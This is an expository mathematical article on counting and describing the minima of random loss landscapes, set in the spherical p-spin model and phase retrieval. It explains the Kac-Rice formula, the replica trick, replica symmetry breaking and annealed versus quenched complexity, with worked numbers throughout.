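# Replica symmetry breaking and the Kac-Rice formula as ways to count and describe the minima of random loss landscapes

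## What does it mean to count the minima of a random loss function?

A loss function assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters, and training searches for a setting where that number is small. If the data are random, so is the loss function, and a different dataset gives a surface with valleys in different places. The number of valleys (local minima) can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and in that case no computer could list them all for a large model. Two methods can still predict, for a typical draw of the data, roughly how many local minima there are, at what loss they lie and how steeply the surface curves upward around them. The Kac-Rice formula counts the points where the slope of the surface is zero. The replica method starts from a free energy, the quantity statistical physicists use to summarise all the states of a system at a given temperature, and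 infers the properties of the minima from it.

The Kac-Rice formula comes from mathematics and the replica method from the physics of disordered materials, although the mathematician Marc Kac contributed to both. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) traces the history. In 1943 Kac worked out the average number of real roots of a polynomial with random Gaussian coefficients. It grows only as $(2/\pi)\log N$ with the degree $N$, and a polynomial of degree 100 has between three and four real roots on average. Stephen Rice obtained related results for random functions of one variable. The replica trick also goes back to Kac, in 1968. Physicists then turned it into a theory of spin glasses, magnets in which the couplings between atoms have random signs and strengths, and Giorgio Parisi's solution of the standard spin-glass model made the trick famous. By 1980 spin-glass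 physicists were also counting the stable states of their models, and the two lines of work have mixed ever since.

Such counts might bear on training because gradient descent can stop only where the slope is zero. Ros and Fyodorov (2022), in *The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm*, argue that the loss level at which local minima become common indicates how low an optimiser reaches before getting trapped. If poor minima vanish once the data are plentiful, that could explain why training succeeds on losses that are far from convex. But Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, point to evidence that poor minima can persist in regimes where optimisation works well. Even an exact count would not determine which minima training finds, because it weights all minima equally, while gradient descent favours those with wide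 basins of attraction.

### A loss built from random data

The main learning example here is the one that Maillard and colleagues study. There is a hidden vector $\theta^*$ with $d$ entries and length one, the signal, and the task is to recover it. The dataset consists of $n$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers. A candidate $\theta$, also of length one, gives the prediction $y_i = x_i\cdot\theta$ for data point $i$, where the true value is $y_i^* = x_i\cdot\theta^*$. A function $\ell$ penalises the mismatch, and the empirical risk is the average penalty:

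$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i, y_i^*).$$

Because $\theta$ has length one, it lies on a sphere, and "minimum" always means a minimum along that sphere. The calculations let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity together, with the sample ratio $\alpha = n/d$, the number of data points per parameter, held fixed. If only $n$ grew, the risk would converge to a smooth deterministic function. At a fixed ratio it still converges at any single $\theta$ chosen in advance, but a high-dimensional sphere contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, and the minima depend on the large random deviations that remain in some of them.

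The overlap $q = \theta\cdot\theta^*$ is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the signal. At $q=1$ recovery is perfect, and at $q=0$ the candidate carries no information about the signal. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to $q=0$, a region called the equator. The share of the surface near overlap $q$ shrinks as $(1-q^2)^{d/2}$. With $d=512$, as in Maillard and colleagues' simulations, points at $q=0.5$ are rarer than points on the equator by a factor of about $10^{32}$. A random starting point for gradient descent has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$, here about 0.04.

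If $\theta$ is chosen before the data are drawn, the pairs $(y_i, y_i^*)$ are Gaussian with variance one and correlation $q$. The label law $\nu$ is the joint distribution of $y$ and $y^*$ over the data points. But the position of a minimum of the risk depends on the data, so $\nu$ can be far from Gaussian at a minimum. The risk is the average of $\ell$ over $\nu$, and the curvature at the minimum also depends on $\nu$.

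In phase retrieval, a problem from optics and imaging, the instrument records the strength of a signal and loses its phase. For real numbers the phase is only a sign, so the data reveal $y^{*2}$ and hide whether $y^*$ was positive or negative. Maillard and colleagues use the penalty

$$\ell(y,y^*) = \frac{(y^2 - y^{*2})^2}{a + y^{*2}}, \qquad a>0.$$

The denominator turns the penalty into a relative error. Without it, a few data points with very large $y^{*2}$ would dominate the sum. It also keeps the second derivative in $y$, which is $(12y^2 - 4y^{*2})/(a+y^{*2})$, from falling below $-4$. For a data point with $y^*=1$ and $a=1$, the penalty is zero at $y=\pm 1$ and rises to 0.5 at $y=0$. Every data point contributes such a double well along its own direction $x_i$, and a sum of many double wells in different directions can easily have valleys that are not apparent from any individual term.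 Since $\theta$ and $-\theta$ always have the same risk, minimizing the risk can at best recover the signal up to its sign.

A critical point of the risk is a $\theta$ at which the gradient along the sphere is zero. The Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives along the sphere, has $d-1$ eigenvalues. The index is the number of negative eigenvalues, which is the number of independent downhill directions. A local minimum has index 0, and a saddle has at least one downhill direction and at least one uphill direction.

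### A simpler landscape: the spherical p-spin model

Empirical risks are awkward to analyse because the loss at a given $\theta$ is an average of nonlinear functions of the data and has no simple Gaussian form. Physicists developed both methods on an easier landscape, the spherical p-spin model. Its variable is a vector $x$ with $N$ entries and length $\sqrt N$, so that $N$ plays the part of $d$. Its loss, which physicists call the energy, is a sum over all products of $p$ entries of $x$, with an independent Gaussian coefficient for each distinct product. In the scaling that Pacco uses, the energy $H$ has mean zero and

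$$\mathbb E\left[H(x)H(x')\right] = \frac N2\left(\frac{x\cdot x'}{N}\right)^p.$$

At every point the energy has variance $N/2$, and the correlation between two points depends only on their overlap $x\cdot x'/N$. For $p=3$, two points at overlap 0.5 have correlation 0.125, so correlations fall off quickly with distance. The natural quantity to work with is the energy density $\epsilon = H/N$, the energy per variable. Papers scale the energy differently. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) leaves the noise strength $\sigma$ free, and setting $\sigma^2 = p!/2$ gives the convention used here.

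For $p=2$, the energy is a quadratic form whose critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix. They come in $N$ opposite pairs, and only one pair consists of minima. For $p \ge 3$, the numbers of critical points and minima both grow exponentially with $N$.

The pure model contains nothing to recover. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, study a version with a signal $v$, also of length $\sqrt N$:

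$$H_r(x) = H(x) - rN\,\frac{q^k}{k}, \qquad q = \frac{x\cdot v}{N}.$$

The number $r$ sets the strength of the pull towards $v$, and $k$ sets how the pull depends on the overlap. With $k=p$, minimising this energy means finding the most likely signal behind a noisy array of numbers with $p$ indices, a problem known as the spiked tensor model. The effect of $k$ is clearest at the equator, $q=0$, where most of the sphere and most of the random minima lie. The slope of the added term is proportional to $q^{k-1}$. For $k=1$ the slope is nonzero at the equator, so the minima shift towards the signal as soon as $r$ is positive, and for $p=3$ only one minimum is left once $r$ exceeds 1.225. For $k=2$ the slope vanishes at the equator but the curvature does not, so the critical points there stay in place but become unstable when the signal is strong enough, and eventually two mirror-image minima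 remain. For $k\ge 3$ both slope and curvature vanish at the equator, and the minima there survive at any finite $r$.

Trivialization means that all minima but one disappear, up to symmetry. In phase retrieval, the sample ratio plays the same role as $r$, because more data per parameter makes the signal stronger relative to the randomness.

### Bulk, outliers and the threshold energy

At a critical point in high dimension, the eigenvalues of the Hessian crowd into a continuous band, the bulk, whose shape is predictable. In the p-spin model the Hessian is a symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries plus a multiple of the identity. The eigenvalues of such a matrix fill a semicircle, a result known as Wigner's law. In Pacco's units the semicircle has half-width $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$ and its centre is at $-\sqrt2\,p\,\epsilon$. The shift of the centre comes from the constraint that $x$ stays on the sphere,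 and it means that lowering the energy slides the whole band towards positive curvature. At high energy the band straddles zero, and a typical critical point is a saddle with a finite fraction of its directions pointing downhill. At low energy the band is entirely positive, and a typical critical point is a minimum. The change happens where the left edge of the band touches zero, at the threshold energy

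$$\epsilon_{\rm th} = -\sqrt{\frac{2(p-1)}{p}}.$$

For $p=3$ this is about $-1.155$, while the deepest minimum is at about $-1.172$. All the model's typical minima lie between these two values.

Critical points at the threshold energy, called threshold states, are marginal minima. The lower edge of their Hessian spectrum is exactly zero, so the surface around them is almost flat in some directions. Even the deepest minima are nearly marginal, since at $\epsilon=-1.172$ the band is centred near 5 and its lower edge is at about 0.07. Marginal minima matter in the study of optimisation because of a result that Ros reviews. For large $N$, gradient descent from a random start, run for a time that does not grow with $N$, approaches the threshold energy and stays above the deepest minimum. In this case the energy that gradient descent approaches can be found from the count, and much of the interest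 in counting minima comes from the hope that the same holds for real losses.

For an empirical risk the bulk has a different shape. Apart from a constant shift due to the sphere, the Hessian is the sum

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \partial_y^2\ell(y_i,y_i^*)\; x_i x_i^\top$$

with each $x_i$ projected onto the directions along the sphere. If every second derivative in this sum were equal to one, the eigenvalues would follow the Marchenko-Pastur law and lie between $(1-1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$ and $(1+1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$, which is 0.25 to 2.25 for $\alpha=4$. In phase retrieval the second derivatives vary from one data point to the next, and some are negative. The band then has to be computed from the label law, which fixes how often each value of the second derivative occurs.

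A signal can also push a single eigenvalue out of the bulk, and the eigenvector of this outlier points partly towards the signal. If we add a term of strength $s$ that acts only along one direction to a large random symmetric matrix whose semicircle runs from $-2$ to 2, the edge of the spectrum does not move as long as $s$ is below 1. Above 1, an eigenvalue detaches and settles at $s+1/s$, for example at 2.5 when $s=2$. This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. In the Hessians of interest here, the outlier appears at the lower end of the band. If it is negative, what looked like a minimum is a saddle with one downward direction, which leads towards the signal.

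A single one of the Hessian's $d$ eigenvalues does not change the exponential growth rate of the determinant in the Kac-Rice formula, so a count that constrains only the bulk of the eigenvalues includes saddles with a few downhill directions as well as true minima. Maillard and colleagues therefore also require that the surface not curve downward in the direction of the signal. The resulting count is still an upper bound on the number of minima.

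### The average number and the typical number

The number of critical points can grow exponentially with $N$, so we measure it on a logarithmic scale. If $\mathcal N$ is the number of critical points of some kind, say minima with energy density $\epsilon$ and overlap $q$, the complexity $\Sigma$ is the growth rate in $\mathcal N \approx e^{N\Sigma}$. Pacco's formula for the pure model with $p=3$ gives $\Sigma\approx0.35$ at energy zero, where the critical points are saddles, and $\Sigma\approx0.013$ at the threshold. Even the second value corresponds to roughly half a million critical points at $N=1000$, if we ignore factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. A complexity of zero is compatible with two minima, or with a number that grows like a power of $N$. A negative complexity means that points of that kind exist only in exponentially rare landscapes.

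The number $\mathcal N$ varies from one random landscape to another, so its growth rate can be defined in more than one way. The annealed complexity, $\frac1N\log\mathbb E[\mathcal N]$, is the growth rate of the average number. The quenched complexity, $\frac1N\mathbb E[\log\mathcal N]$, is the average growth rate, and it describes the typical landscape. The two can differ greatly because they apply the average and the logarithm in opposite orders.

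Suppose that a landscape has $e^{3N}$ minima with probability $e^{-N}$, and $e^N$ minima otherwise. The average is

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal N] = e^{-N}e^{3N} + (1-e^{-N})\,e^{N} \approx e^{2N},$$

so the annealed complexity is 2. The average of the logarithm is $N + 2Ne^{-N}$, so the quenched complexity is 1. At $N=10$ a typical landscape has about 22,000 minima and the average is about 485 million. Hardly any landscape comes near that average: one in 22,000 has far more minima, about $10^{13}$, and all the others have far fewer. At $N=100$ an experimenter would have to generate around $10^{43}$ landscapes to meet one of the exceptional ones, yet they would still fix the average.

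Ros gives the general version of this argument. If the growth rate takes the value $y$ with probability about $e^{-Nf(y)}$, the average number of minima grows at a rate equal to the largest value of $y - f(y)$, while the typical number grows at the value of $y$ where $f(y)=0$. The annealed complexity is therefore never smaller than the quenched one. Where the annealed complexity is negative, the average number of minima tends to zero, and a typical landscape contains none. Where it is positive, a typical landscape may or may not contain minima. The two complexities coincide in the pure p-spin model, but Ros and colleagues show that they differ when a signal is present.

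### The replica trick

The quenched complexity is the harder of the two to compute, because the average of a logarithm rarely has a closed form. The replica trick replaces it with averages of powers. For any positive number $X$,

$$\log X = \lim_{n\to0}\frac{X^n-1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[\log X] = \lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[X^n]-1}{n}.$$

When $n$ is a whole number, $X^n$ is a product of $n$ identical factors, which we can treat as $n$ copies (replicas) of the system in the same random landscape. We compute $\mathbb E[X^n]$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, obtain a formula in $n$, and then treat $n$ as a continuous variable and let it go to zero.

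If $X$ is the number of critical points $\mathcal N$, the trick gives the quenched complexity, and the copies are $n$ critical points of one landscape. Ros and colleagues call this the replicated Kac-Rice method. In the replica method itself, $X$ is the partition function $Z=\int e^{-\beta H(x)}dx$, which adds up all points of the landscape with a weight that favours low energy. As the inverse temperature $\beta$ grows, the weight concentrates on the deepest minima, and $-\log Z/\beta$ tends to the lowest energy.

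The step from whole numbers to $n\to0$ has no general proof, and the toy case shows how it can fail. There the $n$-th moment is approximately

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal N^n] \approx e^{N(3n-1)} + e^{Nn}.$$

For every whole number $n\ge1$, the first term, which comes from the exceptional landscapes, is much larger than the second. Continuing that term alone to $n=0$ gives $e^{-N}$, but $\mathcal N^0$ equals 1. The second term is larger below $n=\frac12$, and its exponent $Nn$ gives the correct growth rate of 1. A replica calculation therefore depends on choosing the right solution near $n=0$, which in practice means guessing how the copies are arranged relative to one another.

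The overlaps between copies enter as soon as one averages over the randomness. For the p-spin model,

$$\mathbb E\left[e^{-\beta\sum_a H(x^a)}\right] = \exp\left(\frac{N\beta^2}{4}\sum_{a,b=1}^n Q_{ab}^p\right), \qquad Q_{ab}=\frac{x^a\cdot x^b}{N}.$$

Before averaging, the copies share a landscape but do not interact. Averaging over the random landscape introduces an attraction between them, because copies that favour low energy end up in the same valleys. This attraction depends only on the overlaps, so the number of variables drops from $Nn$ to $n(n-1)/2$. For large $N$, the calculation then requires finding the matrix $Q$ that dominates the integral. There is no way to search all $n\times n$ matrices as $n$ goes to zero, so one assumes a form for $Q$.

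Replica symmetry (RS) is the assumption that all pairs of different copies have the same overlap $q$. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* shows that the entries of $Q$ are the overlaps between the system's equilibrium states, so a single value can be right only if there is one such state. At zero temperature, a single state corresponds to a landscape with one dominant valley.

One step of replica symmetry breaking (1RSB) divides the copies into groups of size $m$, with overlap $q_1$ inside a group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ between groups. According to *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019), the first such proposal, by Blandin, fixed the group size at two. In the modern version $m$ is free. Among $n$ copies, the fraction of pairs that share a group is $(m-1)/(n-1)$, which becomes $1-m$ at $n=0$. There $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 and no longer a literal group size. In *Injectivity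 of ReLU networks* (2023), two copies have overlap $q_1$ with probability $1-m$ and overlap $q_0$ with probability $m$. At zero temperature $q_1$ tends to 1, so two copies are either at the bottom of the same minimum or in different minima with overlap $q_0$.

One can repeat the division, with groups inside groups. Parisi found that the standard spin-glass model requires infinitely many repetitions, a limit called full replica symmetry breaking (full RSB). The overlap can then take a continuous range of values, and the states form a hierarchy. *An Introduction to the Theory of Spin Glasses* (2023) compares this hierarchy to a family tree, in which more closely related states have a larger overlap. The spherical p-spin model with $p\ge3$ and no signal needs only 1RSB at low temperature. When each variable is restricted to the values $+1$ and $-1$, the same model passes from 1RSB to full RSB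 as the temperature falls.

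## How does the Kac-Rice formula count critical points?

The formula is easiest to see for a random function $f$ of one variable $t$, where the task is to count the zeros between $a$ and $b$. Choose a small height $\eta$ and mark the stretches of the axis where $|f(t)|<\eta$. Each zero has a stretch of its own, of length about $2\eta/|f'|$, which is long where $f$ crosses gently and short where it crosses steeply. Multiplying each length by $|f'|/(2\eta)$ makes every zero count as exactly one. Letting $\eta$ shrink and averaging over the randomness gives

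$$\mathbb E[\mathcal N]=\int_a^b p_{f(t)}(0)\;\mathbb E\big[\,|f'(t)|\;\big|\;f(t)=0\,\big]\,dt,$$

where $p_{f(t)}(0)$ is the probability density of $f(t)$ at the value zero.

We can test this on $f(t)=A\cos kt+B\sin kt$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent standard Gaussians. This function always has $2k$ zeros between 0 and $2\pi$. At every $t$ its value is a standard Gaussian, with density $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ at zero, and its slope is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation $k$, whose average absolute value is $k\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Multiplying the density by the average absolute slope gives $k/\pi$, and integrating over a length of $2\pi$ gives $2k$. The slope factor is necessary because without it the integral would be about 2.5 for every $k$. If we used the slope without taking its absolute value, upward and downward crossings would cancel and give zero.

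At a critical point on the sphere, all $N-1$ components of the gradient vanish at once. The slope becomes the determinant of the Hessian, because the region around a critical point in which every gradient component stays below $\eta$ has a volume proportional to $\eta^{N-1}/|\det\nabla^2H|$. For critical points near energy density $\epsilon$, the Kac-Rice formula is

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal N(\epsilon)]=\int dx\;p_{\nabla H,H}(0,N\epsilon)\;\mathbb E\big[\,|\det\nabla^2H(x)|\;\big|\;\nabla H=0,\,H=N\epsilon\,\big].$$

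The integral runs over the whole sphere. The density $p_{\nabla H,H}$ measures how likely a given point is to have zero gradient and the required energy. The determinant corrects for the gradient staying near zero over a larger region around flat critical points than around sharply curved ones. To count only points of index $k$, we multiply the determinant by an indicator that is one when the Hessian has exactly $k$ negative eigenvalues and zero otherwise.

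The absolute value of the Hessian determinant makes the formula hard to evaluate. According to Ros, the earliest spin-glass calculations left it out. Without it, each critical point contributes $+1$ or $-1$ according to whether its index is even or odd, and over a whole sphere these contributions sum to 0 or 2 for any smooth landscape, however rugged. The omission matters little at energies where nearly all critical points are minima, but it gives the wrong total when all critical points are counted. Fyodorov (2004), in *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes*, kept the absolute value and reduced the average number of stationary points to a problem about random matrices. He solved this problem exactly at every finite $N$ for a random potential inside a quadratic bowl of strength $\mu$. The average number of stationary points grows exponentially with $N$ when $\mu$ is below a critical value,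 and the complexity is zero above it.

### The calculation for the pure p-spin model

All points of the sphere are statistically equivalent in the pure p-spin model, so the integral is the area of the sphere times the integrand at any one point. The calculation is simpler if we shrink the sphere to radius one and work with $h=\sqrt{2/N}\,H$, which has variance one everywhere. An energy density $\epsilon$ then corresponds to $h=\sqrt{2N}\,\epsilon$.

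The gradient is independent of both the energy and the Hessian at the same point. A reflection of the sphere that fixes $x$ and reverses every direction along the surface there preserves overlaps. The covariance of $H$ depends only on overlaps, so the reflected landscape has the same statistics. The reflection changes the sign of the gradient at $x$ but leaves the energy and the Hessian unchanged, so their correlation with the gradient must be zero. These variables are jointly Gaussian, so zero correlation means independence. The Hessian at a critical point therefore has the same distribution as at any other point with the same energy.

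The energy and the Hessian do depend on each other, because the sphere is curved. A path along the surface bends inwards from its tangent line, so the second derivative of $h$ along the path is the one along the tangent line minus the radial derivative. Since $h$ is a sum of products of $p$ entries, its radial derivative on the unit sphere is $p\,h$. The Hessian is therefore a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, of variance $p(p-1)$ off the diagonal, minus $p\sqrt{2N}\,\epsilon$ times the identity.

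We can write those eigenvalues as $\sqrt{2Np(p-1)}\,(\mu_i-y)$, with

$$y=\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{p-1}},$$

where the $\mu_i$ fill a semicircle of density $\sqrt{2-\mu^2}/\pi$ between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. The logarithm of the determinant is a sum over eigenvalues, so for large $N$ it becomes $N$ times an average over the semicircle. This step needs an argument, because the average of a determinant could in principle come from rare matrices with an unusual spectrum. Ros explains why it does not: the probability of deforming the whole semicircle falls off like $e^{-cN^2}$, and the determinant can gain only a factor exponential in $N$ from the deformation. The semicircle average is

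$$I(y)=\int_{-\sqrt2}^{\sqrt2}\frac{\sqrt{2-\mu^2}}{\pi}\,\log|\mu-y|\,d\mu,$$

which depends only on $|y|$, and for $y\le0$ it equals

$$I(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{y^2-1}{2}+\dfrac y2\sqrt{y^2-2}+\log\dfrac{-y+\sqrt{y^2-2}}{2}, & y\le-\sqrt2,\\[2mm] \dfrac{y^2}{2}-\dfrac{1+\log2}{2}, & -\sqrt2\le y\le0.\end{cases}$$

The first branch applies when all eigenvalues are positive, and the second when $y$ lies inside the semicircle, so that some are negative.

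Each factor in the formula now contributes a term to the growth rate:

| Factor | Logarithm divided by $N$ |
|---|---|
| Area of the unit sphere | $\frac12\log(2\pi e/N)$ |
| Density of the gradient at zero | $-\frac12\log(2\pi p)$ |
| Density of the energy at $\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon^2$ |
| Average absolute determinant | $\frac12\log[2Np(p-1)]+I(y)$ |

In the sum $N$ and $\pi$ cancel, and what remains is the complexity

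$$\Sigma(\epsilon)=\tfrac12\log[2e(p-1)]+I(y)-\epsilon^2.$$

Ros and colleagues give a more general version with a signal, which reduces to this one at $r=0$ and $q=0$. Points at overlap $q$ cover less of the sphere, which adds $\frac12\log(1-q^2)$. The random gradient has to cancel the signal's gradient, which subtracts $r^2q^{2k-2}(1-q^2)/p$. The signal supplies part of the energy, so $\epsilon^2$ becomes $(\epsilon+rq^k/k)^2$. The argument of $I$ also shifts, except when $k=p$. For $p=k=3$, $r=2$, $q=0.5$ and $\epsilon=-1.1547$, the area term subtracts 0.144, the gradient term subtracts 0.063 and the change in the energy term adds 0.186. The complexity falls from $0.013$ without a signal to about $-0.008$, so the average number of critical points at that overlap and energy tends to zero.

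### The numbers for p = 3

For $p=3$ the constant $\frac12\log(4e)$ is 1.1931. At the threshold energy $\epsilon=-1.1547$, $y$ is exactly $-\sqrt2$, $I$ is 0.1534 and $\epsilon^2$ is 1.3333, so $\Sigma=1.1931+0.1534-1.3333=0.0132$. At $\epsilon=-1.17$ the sum is $1.1931+0.1772-1.3689$, or about 0.0015. Complexities near the bottom of the landscape are small differences between much larger numbers, so a one per cent error in any term could be as large as the complexity itself.

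| Energy density | Complexity | Typical critical point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3466 | saddle, half of its directions downhill |
| −1 | 0.0966 | saddle, 2.9% of its directions downhill |
| −1.1547 | 0.0132 | marginal, the spectrum reaches down to zero |
| −1.16 | 0.0096 | minimum |
| −1.17 | 0.0015 | minimum |
| −1.1717 | 0 | the deepest minima |

Complexity describes the limit of large $N$, and the factors it ignores matter at $N=1000$. The exponential alone gives about four critical points near $-1.17$ and half a million at the threshold. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, also computed the prefactors. With them, the average number of critical points at $N=1000$ is some tens of thousands below the threshold, but only about 0.14 below $-1.17$. At least six landscapes in seven therefore have no critical point below $-1.17$ at this size,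 although the complexity there is positive. At $N=10{,}000$, the average number below $-1.17$ is about 25,000.

The lowest minimum of a finite landscape therefore lies somewhat above $-1.1717$. Subag and Zeitouni proved that its energy exceeds $N$ times the limiting value by $\log N/(2c)$ plus a term that stays bounded, where $c$ is the slope of the complexity at its zero (Subag 2026, *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*). Here $c$ is about 0.88, which for $N=1000$ raises the lowest minimum to an energy density of roughly $-1.168$. A simulation of that size that finds no minima at $-1.17$ is consistent with the formula.

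These averages are also typical values. Subag proved that below the threshold the ratio of the actual number to its average tends to one. *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (2020) shows that for saddles of any fixed index, the actual number and its average also grow at the same rate.

### The Hessian spectrum and the index

The eigenvalues in the determinant are those of the Hessian at a critical point with energy density $\epsilon$, so the calculation also gives their distribution, the shifted semicircle described earlier. The fraction of the semicircle's area below zero is the fraction of downhill directions. At $\epsilon=-1$ and $N=1000$, about 29 of the 999 directions are downhill.

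For energies below the threshold, the question is how many critical points still have one or two negative eigenvalues. Auffinger and colleagues answer it with an identity that holds exactly for every $N$. The probability density of the eigenvalues of a Gaussian symmetric matrix contains the product of the distances between all pairs of eigenvalues. The determinant in the Kac-Rice formula is proportional to the product of the distances $|\mu_i-y|$, which is the extra factor that would appear if $y$ were one more eigenvalue of a matrix one size larger. If the Hessian has $k$ negative eigenvalues, then $k$ of the $\mu_i$ lie below $y$, so $y$ takes the place of the larger matrix's eigenvalue number $k+1$, counted from the bottom. Calling that eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the average number of critical points of index $k$ with $y$ in some range $Y$ is

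$$\mathbb E[\mathcal N_k]=2\sqrt{\frac2p}\,(p-1)^{N/2}\;\mathbb E\Big[e^{-N\frac{p-2}{2p}\lambda_k^2}\,\mathbf 1\{\lambda_k\in Y\}\Big].$$

For $p=2$ the exponential disappears and the formula gives two critical points for each eigenvalue, as it should for a quadratic form.

The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of a large matrix lies close to $-\sqrt2$, which is where $y$ stands at the threshold energy. Most minima are therefore close to the threshold. A minimum at lower energy requires $\lambda_0$ to lie outside the semicircle, which has probability about $e^{-NJ}$ with

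$$J(y)=\int_{\sqrt2}^{|y|}\sqrt{s^2-2}\;ds.$$

A saddle of index $k$ at the same energy requires $k+1$ eigenvalues outside the semicircle, each of which contributes a factor $e^{-NJ(y)}$. The complexity of index-$k$ points below the threshold is therefore $\Sigma(\epsilon)-kJ(y)$, so minima outnumber saddles of any given index by a factor that grows exponentially with $N$.

$J$ is small near the threshold. For $p=3$ and $\epsilon=-1.16$ it is about 0.0006, so the exponential factor favours minima over index-1 saddles by less than two to one at $N=1000$ and by about 350 to one at $N=10{,}000$. At $\epsilon=-1.17$, $J$ is about 0.0029, which exceeds the complexity of the minima, so the average number of index-1 saddles tends to zero. Auffinger and colleagues describe the result as a layered structure. For $p=3$, their formulas give only minima between $-1.1717$ and about $-1.1688$, then minima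 and index-1 saddles up to about $-1.1669$, then index-2 saddles as well, and so on towards the threshold. A path from the deepest minimum to any other must climb at least to the lowest index-1 saddle, so it must gain at least about $0.003N$ in energy.

Above the threshold, a minimum requires the entire spectrum to move to one side of $y$. This has a probability of order $e^{-cN^2}$, far smaller than a negative complexity usually implies. Saddles of any fixed index are equally unlikely, so in nearly every landscape, all critical points above the threshold have very many downhill directions.

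Across all energies, the complexity is $\frac12\log(p-1)$ for critical points of every kind and $\frac12\log(p-1)-(p-2)/p$ for minima. With $p=3$ and $N=1000$, there are around $10^{150}$ critical points, of which fewer than a million are minima. Crisanti and Sommers had derived the curve for minima in 1995 by a different, non-rigorous method, and Auffinger and colleagues checked that the two expressions are identical.

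### What the formula requires

The formula requires a landscape with continuous second derivatives and isolated critical points. Gaussian statistics make the calculation easy but are not required. A critical point is isolated if its Hessian is invertible, because the gradient nearby is roughly the Hessian times the displacement and cannot vanish again. For a Gaussian landscape, Auffinger and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee these properties with probability one. The gradient and second derivatives must have a non-degenerate joint distribution at every point, and the second derivatives must not vary too abruptly between points. The p-spin model satisfies both. Marginal minima do not violate the conditions, because the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum reaches zero only as $N \to \infty$, and no eigenvalue is exactly zero at finite $N$.

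The calculation is also simpler when the gradient and the Hessian are independent and the landscape has the same statistics at every point. *Landscape complexity beyond invariance and the elastic manifold* (2021) treats landscapes without rotational symmetry. The determinant can still be computed from a limiting eigenvalue density, but that density is no longer a simple semicircle. A loss that is a sum over data is also no longer Gaussian, and the factors in the Kac-Rice formula become much harder to compute.

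The Kac-Rice formula fails when minima form connected sets, as in phase retrieval with fewer data points than parameters. Every $\theta$ on the sphere that satisfies $x_i\cdot\theta=x_i\cdot\theta^*$ for all $n$ data points has zero loss. With $d=512$ and $n=256$, these solutions form a sphere of dimension 255, and the Hessian at each of them has at least 255 zero eigenvalues. The determinant of the Hessian is therefore zero on the whole set, while the density of the gradient at zero becomes infinite, so their product is undefined. The number of minima is infinite in any case, so it is the wrong quantity to compute. Adding a small random term to the loss would break the set into separate critical points and make the formula applicable, but the count would depend on the added term as well as the original loss.

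Kinks cause the opposite error, in which the formula misses minima. The loss $|\theta-1|+|\theta-2|+|\theta-4|$, with a single parameter $\theta$, has slope $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ on successive stretches. Its minimum is at $\theta=2$, where the slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ without being zero, so counting zeros of the slope misses it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, have kinks throughout parameter space, and a minimum can lie on one. Rounding off each kink over a small width $w$ restores the count in the example, because the slope then passes through zero at a rate of order $1/w$ within a region of width $w$, and the two factors cancel. In a high-dimensional loss, this rounding would give the Hessian very large eigenvalues near every kink, and the limit $w\to 0$ would need care.

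## When does the average number of minima mislead?

The number of minima is a whole number, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a landscape has at least one cannot exceed the average number. A negative annealed complexity therefore rules minima out at large $N$. For the spiked tensor model with $p=3$ and $r=2$, the complexity at overlap 0.5 and energy $-1.1547$ came to about $-0.0076$. If we keep only the exponential factor, at most one landscape in 2,000 has such a critical point at $N=1000$, and the bound falls to about $10^{-33}$ at $N=10{,}000$.

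A positive value does not guarantee that a typical landscape has any minima. In the earlier toy case, the average would still grow like $e^{2N}$ if all but the exceptional landscapes had none. The annealed count can therefore be exponentially larger than the typical number of minima, but not exponentially smaller. If poor minima disappear from the annealed count at some signal strength, or at some sample ratio in phase retrieval, typical landscapes have none there either, but the minima may already have disappeared at a lower value.

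### Why the pure p-spin model is safe

To prove that minima exist, we also need the average of the square of their number. For any count $\mathcal N$,

$$P(\mathcal N\ge 1)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb E[\mathcal N]^2}{\mathbb E[\mathcal N^2]}.$$

The denominator of the bound is the average of the squared number of critical points, which equals the average number of ordered pairs of critical points. If the points in nearly every pair are statistically independent, the ratio of the squared average to this denominator is close to one, and the actual number stays close to its average. If finding one critical point makes others much more likely, the denominator is exponentially larger than the squared average, and the bound is useless.

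In the pure model we can sort the pairs by their overlap $Q$. We compare overlap 0.5 with overlap 0 for $p=3$ at the threshold energy. There are fewer ways to place two points at overlap 0.5, which lowers the growth rate of the number of pairs by 0.144. Two correlated gradients are more likely to vanish together, which adds 0.032, and two correlated energies are more likely to be equally low, which adds 0.099. The sum is about $-0.013$, so pairs at overlap 0.5 are rarer than orthogonal pairs by a factor of roughly 360,000 when $N=1000$. Pairs at every other nonzero overlap are also rarer. Orthogonal points have independent energies and gradients in this model, so the average number of pairs is the square of the average number of points. Subag made this second-moment argument rigorous below the threshold by proving that the actual number of minima approaches its average.

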